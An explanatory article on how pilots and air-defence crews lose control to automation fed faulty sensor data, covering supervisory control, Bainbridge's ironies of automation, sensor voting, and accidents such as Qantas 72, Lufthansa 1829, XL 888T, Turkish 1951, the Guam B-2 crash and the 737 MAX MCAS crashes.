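# How Pilots and Weapon Crews Lose Control to Automation Fed with Faulty Data

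## What does it mean to lose control to an automated system?

Airliners and air defence weapons rely on automation for much of their work. Automation is machinery that does all or part of a task a person used to do. It acts on measurements from sensors, and if a measurement is false, it can do something dangerous while working as its designers intended. A pilot or weapon operator then has to notice and step in, but sometimes cannot or does not.

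On 5 November 2014 an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao. About eight minutes after take-off, two of its three sensors for angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, froze. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Both sensors now sent the flight control computers a constant value of a little over 4 degrees, which did no harm at low speed. To prevent a stall, the computers push the nose down when the angle reaches a limit, and that limit gets smaller as the aircraft flies faster. Shortly before the aircraft reached 31,000 feet, the limit fell below the frozen value. The co-pilot noticed something odd on the airspeed scale and disconnected the autopilot, and the nose dropped. He pulled his sidestick back through as much as three quarters of its travel, but the aircraft kept descending at about 4,000 feet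 a minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick all the way back and levelled off near 27,000 feet.

The computers were still commanding nose down. The captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator. The crew found no procedure in their handbook that fitted, restarted two computers without effect, and exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians. At one point they switched off the air data unit fed by the third sensor, the only one working properly. About 55 minutes after the nose first dropped, they switched off a unit fed by a frozen sensor. The stall protection then shut down, and the aircraft flew normally and landed with nobody hurt.

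Pushing the nose down would have been correct if the wing had really been close to a stall. In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, Dekker and Woods (2024) describe this as the risk of literal-minded automation, which takes actions that fit its model of the world when that model does not match the actual world.

### Supervising a machine

Engineers call the crew's normal job on such an aircraft supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, uses the term for people who set the starting conditions for a computer, watch it and adjust it now and then, while the computer closes the control loop. In this loop, a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, an actuator moves, and the sensor measures the result. A pilot flying a simple aircraft by hand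 is the controller, while a supervisor stands outside the loop, setting goals and intervening when something looks wrong.

The idea grew out of space flight, where radio delays kept ground controllers from steering a distant craft in real time, so some control had to move on board. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) traces the same shift in US Army air defence. Gun crews once found aircraft by eye and ear and fired at whatever threatened them. Crews of the Patriot missile system, which the Army fielded in the early 1980s, manage a computer that can run much of the engagement, and can switch it from semi-automatic to automatic.

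There are many stages between manual and automatic control. Hawley and colleagues reproduce a ten-step scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At step 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves; at step 6, the operator has a limited time to veto before the computer acts; at step 10, the computer acts regardless of the operator. Debates about weapons reduce this scale to three phrases, which Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined for robotic weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop uses force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop selects targets and fires by itself, but an operator can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop selects targets and fires without any human input.

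People in aviation use "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently from people who work on weapons. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024), written by a NASA researcher for air traffic controllers, uses "in the loop" to mean having direct control of the machine and "on the loop" to mean supervising it. The weapons usage is more helpful for questions of override because it specifies what the machine requires from the person before it acts.

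DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that "in the loop" and "on the loop" set no standard for the quality of the human's involvement, and that which phrase applies depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, and on it if the loop is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The A321 supports this objection. Its stall protection formed a smaller loop, from sensor to computer to tail surface, within an aircraft whose pilot seemed fully in the loop with a hand on the stick. That smaller loop needed no approval from the crew and had no switch labelled for overriding it.

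### Three different losses

"Loss of control" can describe an aircraft, a machine's obedience or a person's judgement, and people often slide from one to another.

In accident investigation, losing control usually means that the aircraft has left controlled flight, for example by stalling. A crew can stall an aircraft without any automation, even when every control works.

Losing control can also mean that the operator cannot stop the machine. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its flight control computers, acting on false angle-of-attack data, pitched the nose down. The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. He told the aviation news outlet AIN (2017) that he was "basically a passenger at that point". The aircraft was not close to a stall and then responded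 normally to the stick, so the loss of control in the first sense was slight. But the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), in *In-flight upset* (2011), counted at least 119 people injured, 12 of them seriously.

Finally, an operator whose controls still work can stop using their own judgement. A US Army lawyer whom Human Rights Watch cites, himself a proponent of autonomous weapons, wrote that oversight would not be effective if the operator were merely a "rubber stamp". The ethics article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two forms of the bias. Some users follow the machine without looking at easily available contrary evidence, while others know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. It is debatable whether this is a loss of control, since the operator could have refused. Deference is also often sensible, because a person who freely overrules a machine that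 is right more often than they are will do worse. It is a problem when the operator has good reason not to defer.

### What the sensors measure

Five instruments recur in accidents and mistaken shootdowns.

- An angle-of-attack vane is a small heated fin on the side of the fuselage that swings to line up with the airflow. An encoder turns its rotation into an electrical signal.
- A pitot tube faces forward and measures the pressure of the air rammed into it. Subtracting the pressure of the still air outside gives the airspeed. Ice or an insect nest in the tube makes the result wrong.
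- A radio altimeter sends radio waves downwards and times the echo, which gives the height above whatever lies directly below. (The ordinary altimeter works from air pressure and shows height above a reference level such as the sea.)
- Radar times echoes from distant objects to find their range and direction. Successive echoes give a track, with speed and course.
- IFF, identification friend or foe, is a radio question-and-answer system. A correct coded reply marks an aircraft as friendly. Silence proves little, because a friend's equipment may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code.

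None of these sensors measures exactly what the operator wants to know. No sensor on an A321 detects that the aircraft is about to stall, and no radar detects hostile intent, so software infers both. Errors can also arise after the sensor takes its reading. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* explains that raw readings on an Airbus first go to air data units, which calculate airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. On the Qantas flight, the false values arose in one of these units. The ATSB concluded that the unit had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another.

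### Six countermeasures

To detect, stop or survive a machine's error, a person needs some combination of independent data, a working override, knowledge of the system, practised skill, time, and authority to refuse. Here, "countermeasure" means any of these, not a military decoy or jammer. A countermeasure erodes when it stays nominally in place but becomes less likely to work in an emergency. Erosion can go unnoticed for years because routine operation seldom requires the countermeasure.

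Two sources of data are independent if they do not fail for the same reason. The ATSB found that when the Qantas captain's display began to fluctuate, he flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display, which were steady. Adding sensors does not help if one cause can disable several at once. On the A321, two vanes froze at nearly the same angle, and the computers then rejected the working vane because its readings differed from those of the other two.

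An override is an action that stops an automated command or overcomes it. The A321 captain's pull on the sidestick overcame the command, but only the switch stopped it. Airbus later warned that with two or three vanes blocked, even pulling the sidestick fully back might not stop a descent. An override becomes less effective as the machine gains power relative to the person, or as the steps to use it become harder to find or carry out, which contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019.

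The A321's cockpit had the right switch throughout, but the crew didn't know it would help. Airbus sent operators a procedure on 8 December 2014, a month after the flight, and the European regulator made it mandatory the next day. Crews lose this kind of knowledge when designers add functions that crews never see operating, or that change state without any clear sign. Barshi asks for displays that signal such changes, and for operators to maintain a "proper paranoia" about reliable machines.

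A pilot can know what to do and still lack the skill to do it. After the second pitch-down, the Qantas captain flew for about 45 minutes without autopilot or automatic thrust, and landed. A pilot who rarely flies without these systems will be worse at it.

The time crews have to respond varies widely. The A321 crew had most of an hour because the captain could hold the aircraft level while the others worked on the problem, but the Qantas crew had two seconds in the first moments of the pitch-down. In air defence, faster incoming threats leave less time, which Hawley and colleagues give as a reason crews need automation.

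Authority to refuse is permission, in an organisation's rules and habits, to go against the machine. An operator may have a working switch but good reason to believe that using it will end their career. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American services with similar technology. It finds a bias towards the system in the Army's handling of Patriot and a bias towards the human in the Navy's handling of Aegis, its shipborne combat system. It connects both biases with harm, so authority does not guarantee that the person will use it well.

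These six are not freely interchangeable. The A321's switch was useless until the crew knew to use it, and the captain's steady pull on the stick gave them time to learn that.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives the classic explanation of why countermeasures erode in a system that works well. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

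Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to remove that person from the system. But the designer's own mistakes can cause operating problems, and the operator still has to do whatever the designer can't work out how to automate. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer has given little thought to supporting, mostly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

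Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and oscillates around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like a novice. He will then find it hard to tell whether a bad response comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. Because he takes over when something is wrong, he needs more skill than average and a lighter workload than usual.

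An operator who takes over must also work out what to do, which requires knowing how the process behaves. Operators develop this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching without practice does not replace that. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who must act suddenly has no time to do so, and decides on minimal information.

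The operator's remaining job is to monitor the automation. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Her deeper objection is that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." The computer is there because it decides faster than the operator and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot check its decisions as they are made and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is a poor standard for checking the computer.

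Bainbridge's paper is five pages long and reports no experiment of her own, so it is an argument based on other people's findings. "Impossible" is probably too strong for a cockpit, which is busier than a vigilance laboratory, and how far pilots' skills fade has to be measured. Her argument also does not show that automation makes flying more dangerous overall. The ATSB knew of only one case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340 in which the flaw behind the Qantas accident had pitched an aircraft down. But that rarity is part of her point, because nobody gets to practise handling such an event in ordinary work. She thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, but that training was limited too, because a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen.

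Her remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops. Where shutting down is cheap and simple, the system should shut itself down, but an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised instead. If a failure develops slowly enough, thoroughly practised responses can give the operator time to think. She did not expect the operator to handle failures that unfold within a few seconds. These need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

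## How does a false measurement become a command to the aircraft?

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems, not people, to handle failures that unfold within seconds. Aircraft designers leave bad sensor data to flight computers, which compare readings many times a second, discard those that look wrong and act on the rest without asking the crew.

The ATSB described the steps on the Airbus A330 in its investigation of Qantas flight 72. Each air data unit labels the quantities it calculates, such as angle of attack, and flags them as valid or invalid. The flight control computers ignore invalid values, compare the rest across the three units, and derive one value for each quantity. They then apply a control law, a set of rules that turns the pilot's stick movements and the flight data into positions for the control surfaces. Hydraulic actuators move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail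 that pitch the nose up or down. If a false value is flagged as valid and passes the comparison, the command will be wrong even if every later step works correctly.

### Comparison and voting

Redundancy means measuring the same quantity with more than one sensor. If two sensors disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong, so the safe response is usually to stop using both and leave the job to the pilot.

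With three sensors, a computer can vote out a faulty reading. The simplest method is to use the median, which excludes a single wild reading because that reading will be the highest or lowest of the three. The A330's computers do this for most quantities. They also reject part of an air data unit for the rest of the flight if one of its values stays too far from the median for too long. The ATSB notes that the crew gets no warning or caution message when this happens.

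Computers can also check whether a reading is plausible. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* gives the example of an angle-of-attack vane at take-off, which should swing as the nose comes up, then behave differently as the aircraft accelerates. A vane that does not move when it should is probably faulty, whatever the other vanes read. Engineers can also estimate a quantity from other measurements, a method called analytical or virtual redundancy.

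Suppose an aircraft has three angle-of-attack vanes, two frozen at 4° and a third that correctly reads 12°. The median is 4°, so if the computers reject any reading more than 3° from the median, they reject the only correct one. They would also reject it if they used the average, 6.7°, because the correct reading is 5.3° from the average and the frozen ones are only 2.7° from it. In both cases the computers use 4°, and stall protection set to act at 11° does nothing, although the wing has already passed that angle.

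An aircraft with only two vanes, one frozen and one working, would have been better off, because the 8° gap between them would have exposed a fault. With the third vane, the system accepted a wrong reading as valid instead of revealing the disagreement.

Voting uses agreement between sensors as evidence that their readings are correct. This is reasonable when sensors fail independently, since two unrelated faults rarely produce the same wrong number at the same time. Voting fails when one cause disables several supposedly independent sensors or computers, which is called a common-cause failure. In 2009, for example, ice blocked the airspeed tubes of Air France flight 447.

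In an invented example, each of the three vanes freezes on one flight in 100,000. If they freeze independently, two will freeze together on about three flights in ten billion. But if one freezing in ten comes from a cause that affects two vanes at once, a double freeze will happen on about one flight in a million, over 3,000 times as often. A designer who multiplies the individual probabilities will therefore miss nearly all of the risk.

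Vanes that freeze also tend to agree with each other. In steady cruise, all three vanes show nearly the same small angle, so any that freeze then will stick at similar values. They will match the working vane too until the aircraft changes speed or manoeuvres, so comparing the vanes won't reveal the fault until the angle of attack starts to matter.

A check against physics could resolve a disagreement between angle-of-attack sensors. A wing's lift grows with the square of the airspeed, so an aircraft that slows from 167 to 99 knots in level flight, with the same weight and flap setting, must increase its angle of attack to make up for a roughly 2.8-fold loss of lift. A vane that reads 4° throughout the slowdown must therefore be wrong.

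### Two frozen vanes at low speed

These speeds come from XL Airways Germany flight 888T. On 27 November 2008, a crew took off from Perpignan, France, to check the systems of a leased Airbus A320 that the airline was about to return to Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without masking the angle-of-attack sensors. Water got inside at least two of them and froze at about 32,000 feet, fixing the vanes at 4.2° and 3.7°, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the French investigators' final report.

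One of the checks was to slow down until the stall protection activated. Airbus's manual for such flights sets a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, but air traffic control had refused some of the crew's manoeuvres, and they improvised this check at about 4,000 feet. The captain pulled the stick all the way back and waited. The protection could not trigger because two vanes were frozen at cruise angles. The third vane, which still worked, set off the stall warning at 99 knots with the nose 18.6° up.

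The captain added thrust and pushed the nose down, the standard response. But while the aircraft slowed, its automatic stabiliser trim had gradually moved the whole horizontal tail to its full nose-up position, where it can overpower the smaller elevators that the pilot moves with the stick. As the aircraft rolled and pitched, its airspeed readings diverged, and the flight control system treated this as a failure of all three air data computers. The system dropped to direct law, its most basic mode, in which the pilot has to trim by hand. The displays showed a message to use manual trim, but nobody touched the trim wheel. The nose rose to more than 50°, and the aircraft fell into the sea 62 seconds after the first stall warning. All seven people on board died.

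The crew had ways to detect the fault. The limit speeds on their displays were wrong, but their printed programme of checks also gave speeds for the test. The French investigators listed the crew's failure to use those speeds in their statement of the cause, which is quoted in the aviation safety article *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*. The aircraft had also run a version of the physics check. It calculated its weight from the angle of attack and compared the result with the take-off weight less the fuel burned. The two figures disagreed, so it displayed a message to check the weight, which the crew did not notice. A check has to allow for the possibility that the system will fail, but two of the investigators, David and Sartorius (2011), write in *Hands across the sea* that the crew were demonstrating the protection rather than checking it.

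### Two frozen vanes at high speed

Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 that left Bilbao in 2014, had almost the same fault, with vanes stuck at 4.2° and 4.6°. The stuck vanes triggered its stall protection unnecessarily, whereas the fault on the XL flight had kept the protection from acting when the crew needed it.

Speed made the difference, because the protection's threshold falls as the aircraft flies faster. At 67.5 per cent of the speed of sound, the BFU gives a threshold of 4.2°, and the angle calculated from the two frozen vanes was 0.3° above it. The protection acts at the threshold when the autopilot is off, but allows a further degree when it is on. So when the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, which was a sensible response to odd indications, the nose-down command began at once. It would probably have come later anyway, since the threshold would have kept falling as the aircraft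 accelerated.

Normally the protection lowers the nose until the measured angle returns to the threshold. Here the measured angle was frozen, so lowering the nose could not reduce it. The aircraft also sped up as it descended, which lowered the threshold. The pilot can pull against the protection, but only up to a second, higher limit, which was 5.8° when the descent began and also falls as speed increases. If that limit drops below the frozen value, even a full pull commands a smaller angle than the computers are measuring, and the nose keeps going down. This would explain Airbus's warning that a full pull might not be enough.

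As long as the computers accept units 1 and 2, they calculate the angle from those two alone and use unit 3 only for comparison, so the vote did not start the descent. They rejected unit 3, the good one, 62 seconds after the autopilot went off. The maintenance display then showed a fault message for sensor 3. The airline's technicians read this message from the ground and suggested switching off unit 3 if necessary. The crew switched it off, which changed nothing because the computers were no longer using it, and then switched it back on.

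About seven minutes after the descent began, the aircraft automatically sent technicians on the ground the readings from all three sensors, which held the evidence that later solved the problem. The technicians wrote to the crew 41 minutes later that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. They suggested switching off both units, then perhaps only unit 2. When the crew switched off unit 2, the flight control computers had only one accepted source left and nothing to compare it with, so they dropped to alternate law, a mode with fewer protections. This stopped the stall protection, and the crew regained control.

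A December 2012 revision to the A320 family's flight manual already contained a similar remedy. In it, EASA (2012), the European aviation regulator, instructed crews to level off and leave only one air data unit on if the band marking the protection speed moved rapidly by more than 30 knots during a manoeuvre such as a turn. The Lufthansa aircraft was turning, and the captain saw the band rising unusually fast. The BFU's interim report does not mention this revision.

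The ATSB found that when Airbus designed the A330 and A340, it recognised that two similar wrong values could make the computers reject the correct one, but considered a simultaneous failure "extremely improbable". The XL and Lufthansa aircraft were from the smaller A320 family, so they do not directly test that estimate, but they show how such a failure can happen. On the XL aircraft, one careless rinse wetted both sensors. The cause is less clear in the Lufthansa case, because the manufacturer examined all three sensors and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage.

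### Spikes that pass a filter

On Qantas flight 72, seven weeks before the XL accident, only one of the three air data units was faulty. A median would have excluded its false values. The A330's designers had avoided the median for angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong in the same direction, and the median would then be one of their wrong values instead of the reading from sensor 1 on the left. The computers therefore averaged sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, and relied on a filter to keep out false values. This meant that a single faulty unit could corrupt the result if its false values got past the filter.

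The filter compared the three values 25 times a second. If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the deviation lasted more than one second, they rejected the unit. This dealt well with a value that jumped and stayed wrong, one that drifted, or a single brief spike. It failed when a second spike arrived at exactly the wrong moment, as the ATSB reconstructed from simulations by Airbus:

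1. The angle from unit 1 jumped from about 2.3° to 50.6°. The computers held the old value of 2.3°.
2. The spike ended within a second, too soon for the computers to reject the unit.
3. At 1.2 seconds the hold expired. The computers accepted the next values without comparing them or limiting how fast the result could change.
4. A second spike was present at that moment. The average of 50.6° and 2.3° is about 26°, and the computers used this figure.

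Averaging brought the absurd reading of 50.6° into the accepted range of −10° to 30°. If the averaged figure had fallen outside that range, the computers would have dropped to alternate law and turned off the stall protection.

The stall protection then ordered 4° of nose-down elevator, and a second function, which counters a tendency of the nose to rise at high speed, added 6°. Both stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, so the captain's stick had no effect at first. The aircraft pitched to 8.4° below the horizon, throwing almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt up to the ceiling. Less than three minutes later, a more complicated run of at least four spikes caused a second, weaker pitch-down.

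The aircraft had three primary flight computers, each with two channels that checked each other. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but both worked from the same specification, which contained the flaw. The channels disagreed briefly because they sampled the data at slightly different times. That disagreement triggered fault messages about the flight computers, even though they were working as designed, and switched control from one computer to another with the same flaw.

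Reviews, a safety assessment and tests in 1991 and 1992 had all missed the gap. The unit's behaviour was very rare, with three known cases in over 128 million hours of operation, two of them in the same unit on the same aircraft. Airbus redesigned the filter after the accident.

### One wrong altimeter

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter showed a height of −8 feet, the Dutch Safety Board (2010) found. The right radio altimeter and the pressure altimeter were correct, according to the preliminary report that the UK Flight Safety Committee (2009) reproduced. But the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, used the height from the left radio altimeter.

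Just before touchdown, the autothrottle closes the throttles so that the aircraft settles onto the runway. It normally does this below 27 feet, with the flaps extended far enough for landing. The flaps were extended and the measured height was below 27 feet, so the autothrottle closed the throttles even though the aircraft was at about 2,000 feet. In a human factors report for the Board, Dekker points out that the autothrottle was now landing the aircraft while the autopilot was still flying it down the approach path. Without power, the autopilot could stay on the path only by continuing to raise the nose as the speed fell.

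The crew had joined the approach path from above and needed to descend steeply, so idle engines would not have looked wrong at first. According to the timeline in AeroSafety World (2010), the aircraft was flying at 175 knots when the throttles closed. About a minute later, at 750 feet, it slowed through 144 knots, its intended approach speed. The stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, went off 24 seconds later, at 460 feet. The crash killed nine people and injured 120.

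The speed was on the pilots' displays throughout, and they could have pushed the throttles forward, but it was harder for them to know why they might need to. They had noticed trouble with the left radio altimeter earlier in the descent, but no warning connected it with the autothrottle. According to the accident findings reproduced by BAAA, an archive of air accidents, the crew could not have known which altimeter the autothrottle was using, and their manuals had no procedure for radio altimeter errors. AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say* reports that investigators also found two earlier occurrences of the altimeter problem on the flight recorder, but nobody had told the crew about them.

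The autothrottle relied on the first altimeter, so the second was no help. Comparing the two would have shown a gap of nearly 2,000 feet. MCAS, the 737 MAX function involved in two later crashes, also acted on a single sensor at a time.

### An error stored before take-off

A person's adjustment can also make a sensor send false data to the computers. The US Air Force's B-2 stealth bomber has 24 air-pressure sensors, and its computers use their readings to calculate airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. Moisture had got into three of the sensors before a flight from Guam on 23 February 2008. Their readings differed from those of the other 21, and the aircraft's computers indicated that a recalibration was needed, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported from the accident board's briefing.

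Calibrating a sensor is like setting a kitchen scale to zero. If something is on the scale at the time, every weight measured after it is removed will be wrong. The maintainers calibrated the wet sensors without first switching on the heaters that would have dried them, and so stored a false correction. Calibration made the wet sensors agree with the majority of 21, which had been right, and so removed useful evidence of a fault without correcting the error.

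On take-off the B-2 was flying 12 knots slower than its displays showed. SpaceWar's *B-2 Accident Report Released* (2008) says the flight computers also calculated a negative angle of attack, as if the air were meeting the wing from above. The computers pitched the nose up by about 30° immediately after lift-off, when the bomber was too low and slow to recover. Both pilots ejected as the left wing touched the ground.

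By then, the pilots' skill was unlikely to save the aircraft. The useful countermeasure was knowledge on the ground about moisture in the sensors. In Stars and Stripes' *Report faults computer in Guam B-2 crash*, Major General Floyd Carpenter, the head of the accident board, said that nobody had known the sensors to get wet before a flight. But in AviationPros' *Air Force* (2008), he said that a technique for drying them existed, and that the crash probably would not have happened if everyone in the B-2 programme had known about it. The Air Force put the loss at $1.4 billion.

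### Data corrupted inside a computer

An error can arise in the computer itself even when the sensors are good and correctly calibrated. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down for four or five seconds at 35,000 feet. The autopilot stayed on throughout and corrected the path after the aircraft lost about 100 feet. The crew diverted to Tampa. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that JetBlue traced the fault to one of the two elevator-aileron computers, which control pitch and roll, and that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought the movement had probably occurred as control switched between them.

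Airbus blamed radiation. A high-energy particle that passes through a memory chip can flip a bit, turning a zero into a one or the reverse. Engineers call this a single event upset. A flipped bit can change a number a little or a lot. In eight-digit binary, the number 4 is 00000100. Changing the second digit gives 01000100, which is 68 and can't be recognized as wrong from its digits alone.

On 28 November Airbus told airlines that one version of the computer's software, L104, left it vulnerable, and that in the worst case the elevators could move far enough to overstress the aircraft. EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight. For most aircraft this meant going back to an earlier software version. The action covered about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half the A320-family fleet, and by 1 December fewer than 100 were still waiting for the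 change, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, Belgium's solar research centre.

Airbus tested possible causes in a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out everything except radiation. That is weaker evidence than finding the corrupted bit. EASA was more cautious. In its directive, quoted in Clarke's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft*, it called a malfunction of the computer "a possible contributing factor".

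Airbus also spoke of intense solar radiation, but on 30 October there was no burst of energetic protons from the Sun, which is the usual solar cause of flipped bits. The SIDC considers a cosmic ray, a particle from beyond the solar system, more likely. This is no reason to doubt the software change, since either kind of particle can flip a bit. But it does affect how airlines could manage the risk, because they could reroute or delay flights during a solar storm, while cosmic rays arrive all the time and without warning.

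The NTSB's preliminary report of 29 January 2026 describes a pitch excursion in smooth air that left 18 passengers and four cabin crew with minor injuries. The report gives early facts, and the radiation explanation still comes from Airbus.

The SIDC article compares the flight with Qantas 72. In that case, the ATSB judged several triggers unlikely, including software faults and electromagnetic interference, but said it had too little evidence to decide whether a particle strike had been involved. The article misreads this finding and says the ATSB considered a single event upset, the kind of fault a particle strike can cause, extremely unlikely.

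On 4 August 2026 another A320, on an Air India flight from Phuket to New Delhi, registered the loss of all three hydraulic systems within four seconds while cruising at 36,000 feet. The autopilot disconnected, the aircraft pitched up and then down, and 24 people were injured, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). The systems began to recover about nine seconds after the first loss. Airbus found that the pilots could not use the elevators or ailerons for about four seconds. India's accident investigators are still working on the case and have not yet said why the aircraft registered the losses. The hydraulic pressure may really have dropped.

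## Why could the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft not overrule MCAS?

The false commands on the Qantas and JetBlue flights ended within seconds, but on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft they recurred for minutes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, one false angle-of-attack reading activated MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which trims the nose down.

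Both crews had a trim switch under the thumb that stopped MCAS immediately, and two switches between the seats that cut its power. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had used those two switches and landed safely.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX's engines have a larger fan than those of the previous 737 generation, the NG, and sit in redesigned casings. During early design work, Boeing found that the new engines and casings pushed the nose up when the angle of attack was already high, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019). A pilot who pulls the control column back towards a stall should have to pull harder and harder, because the growing effort warns of the stall. If the engines help to raise the nose, the column gets lighter as the aircraft nears a stall, which weakens that warning.

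Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS, which tilts the horizontal tail to push the nose down, so that the pilot has to pull harder to raise the nose further. The first version operated at medium speeds. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where the tail has to move further for the same effect because slower air pushes on it less.

MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted, and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack vanes and two flight control computers, but only one computer at a time could send MCAS commands, and it used the vane on its own side without comparing the reading with the other vane's. The left computer sent the commands on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight, according to the Ethiopian accident investigation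 bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

### What a partial correction cost

A scale in the cockpit shows the stabiliser's position in units of one degree, from 0, fully nose down, to about 17, fully nose up. The Ethiopian aircraft took off with the stabiliser at 5.6 units. MCAS moved it at 0.27 units a second, three times the computers' usual trim rate with the flaps retracted. On that flight, a full activation lasted nine seconds and moved the stabiliser 2.5 units. The computer calculated the size of each movement from the angle of attack and the speed. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), found in its review of the MAX that the calculation did not account for how far nose down the stabiliser already was.

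In a real approach to a stall, the nose would drop, the measured angle would fall below a threshold, and MCAS would return the stabiliser to roughly its original position. A pilot could also stop or reverse the movement at any time with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. Releasing the switches reset MCAS, and if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again. EAIB attributes this design to an assumption that pilots would trim all the way back to neutral before releasing the switches.

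With a faulty vane, the measured angle of attack could stay high regardless of the aircraft's actual angle. As on the Lufthansa A321, lowering the nose did not stop the computer's nose-down commands. The A321's command was continuous, but MCAS pushed the nose down, stopped when the pilot trimmed, and then pushed it down again.

The pilot's switches also moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did, at about 0.2 units a second to judge from the Ethiopian data. Suppose that each activation takes away 2.5 units and the pilot trims back 2.0 before letting go. Each round then loses 0.5 units. Starting from 4.6 units, the position after *n* rounds is

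4.6 − (2.5 − 2.0) × *n*

which gives 2.1 units after five rounds. The sixth activation would take away another 2.5, so it reaches the end of the scale after about eight seconds. A round takes about 24 seconds: nine for MCAS, ten for the pilot and five of waiting. So a pilot who corrects 80 per cent of every movement runs out of trim in a little over two minutes. One who trims back only 0.2 units each time runs out during the second activation.

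A pilot who fully reversed each MCAS activation lost no trim overall, but had to keep doing it. Reacting early helped, because three seconds of MCAS took away only 0.8 units of trim, which the pilot could restore by holding the switch for four seconds. A brief tap on the switch was worse than not trimming at all, because MCAS could act again once the pilot released the switch. The tap regained perhaps 0.2 units before MCAS took away another 2.5, whereas MCAS would have activated only once if the pilot had not trimmed. Pilots could not have worked this out in the cockpit without knowing that releasing the switch reset MCAS.

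### Two Lion Air flights with the same fault

On the Lion Air aircraft, the left vane read about 20° higher than the right one. The FAA, citing Indonesia's final report, notes that a repairer had miscalibrated the left vane, a replacement, and that nobody detected the error during the repair or the installation. A vane with a constant error still moves as the nose rises, so it would pass a check designed to catch a stuck one.

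According to the NTSB's description of the recorder data, the captain's stick shaker went off on the first of the two flights as the nose lifted for take-off, and continued for the whole flight. The left airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the right ones, because the computers use the angle of attack to calculate airspeed and altitude. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew trimmed it back up. After several rounds, they realised that the aircraft was trimming by itself, and the captain used the two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately. He switched it off again, and the crew trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight. They worked through the checklists for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway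 stabiliser.

After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light related to the feel of the controls. The aircraft's log had no entry about the continuous stick shaker or the runaway stabiliser checklist. According to the Indonesian findings reproduced by BAAA, this left the maintenance crew in Jakarta and the next pilots without that information.

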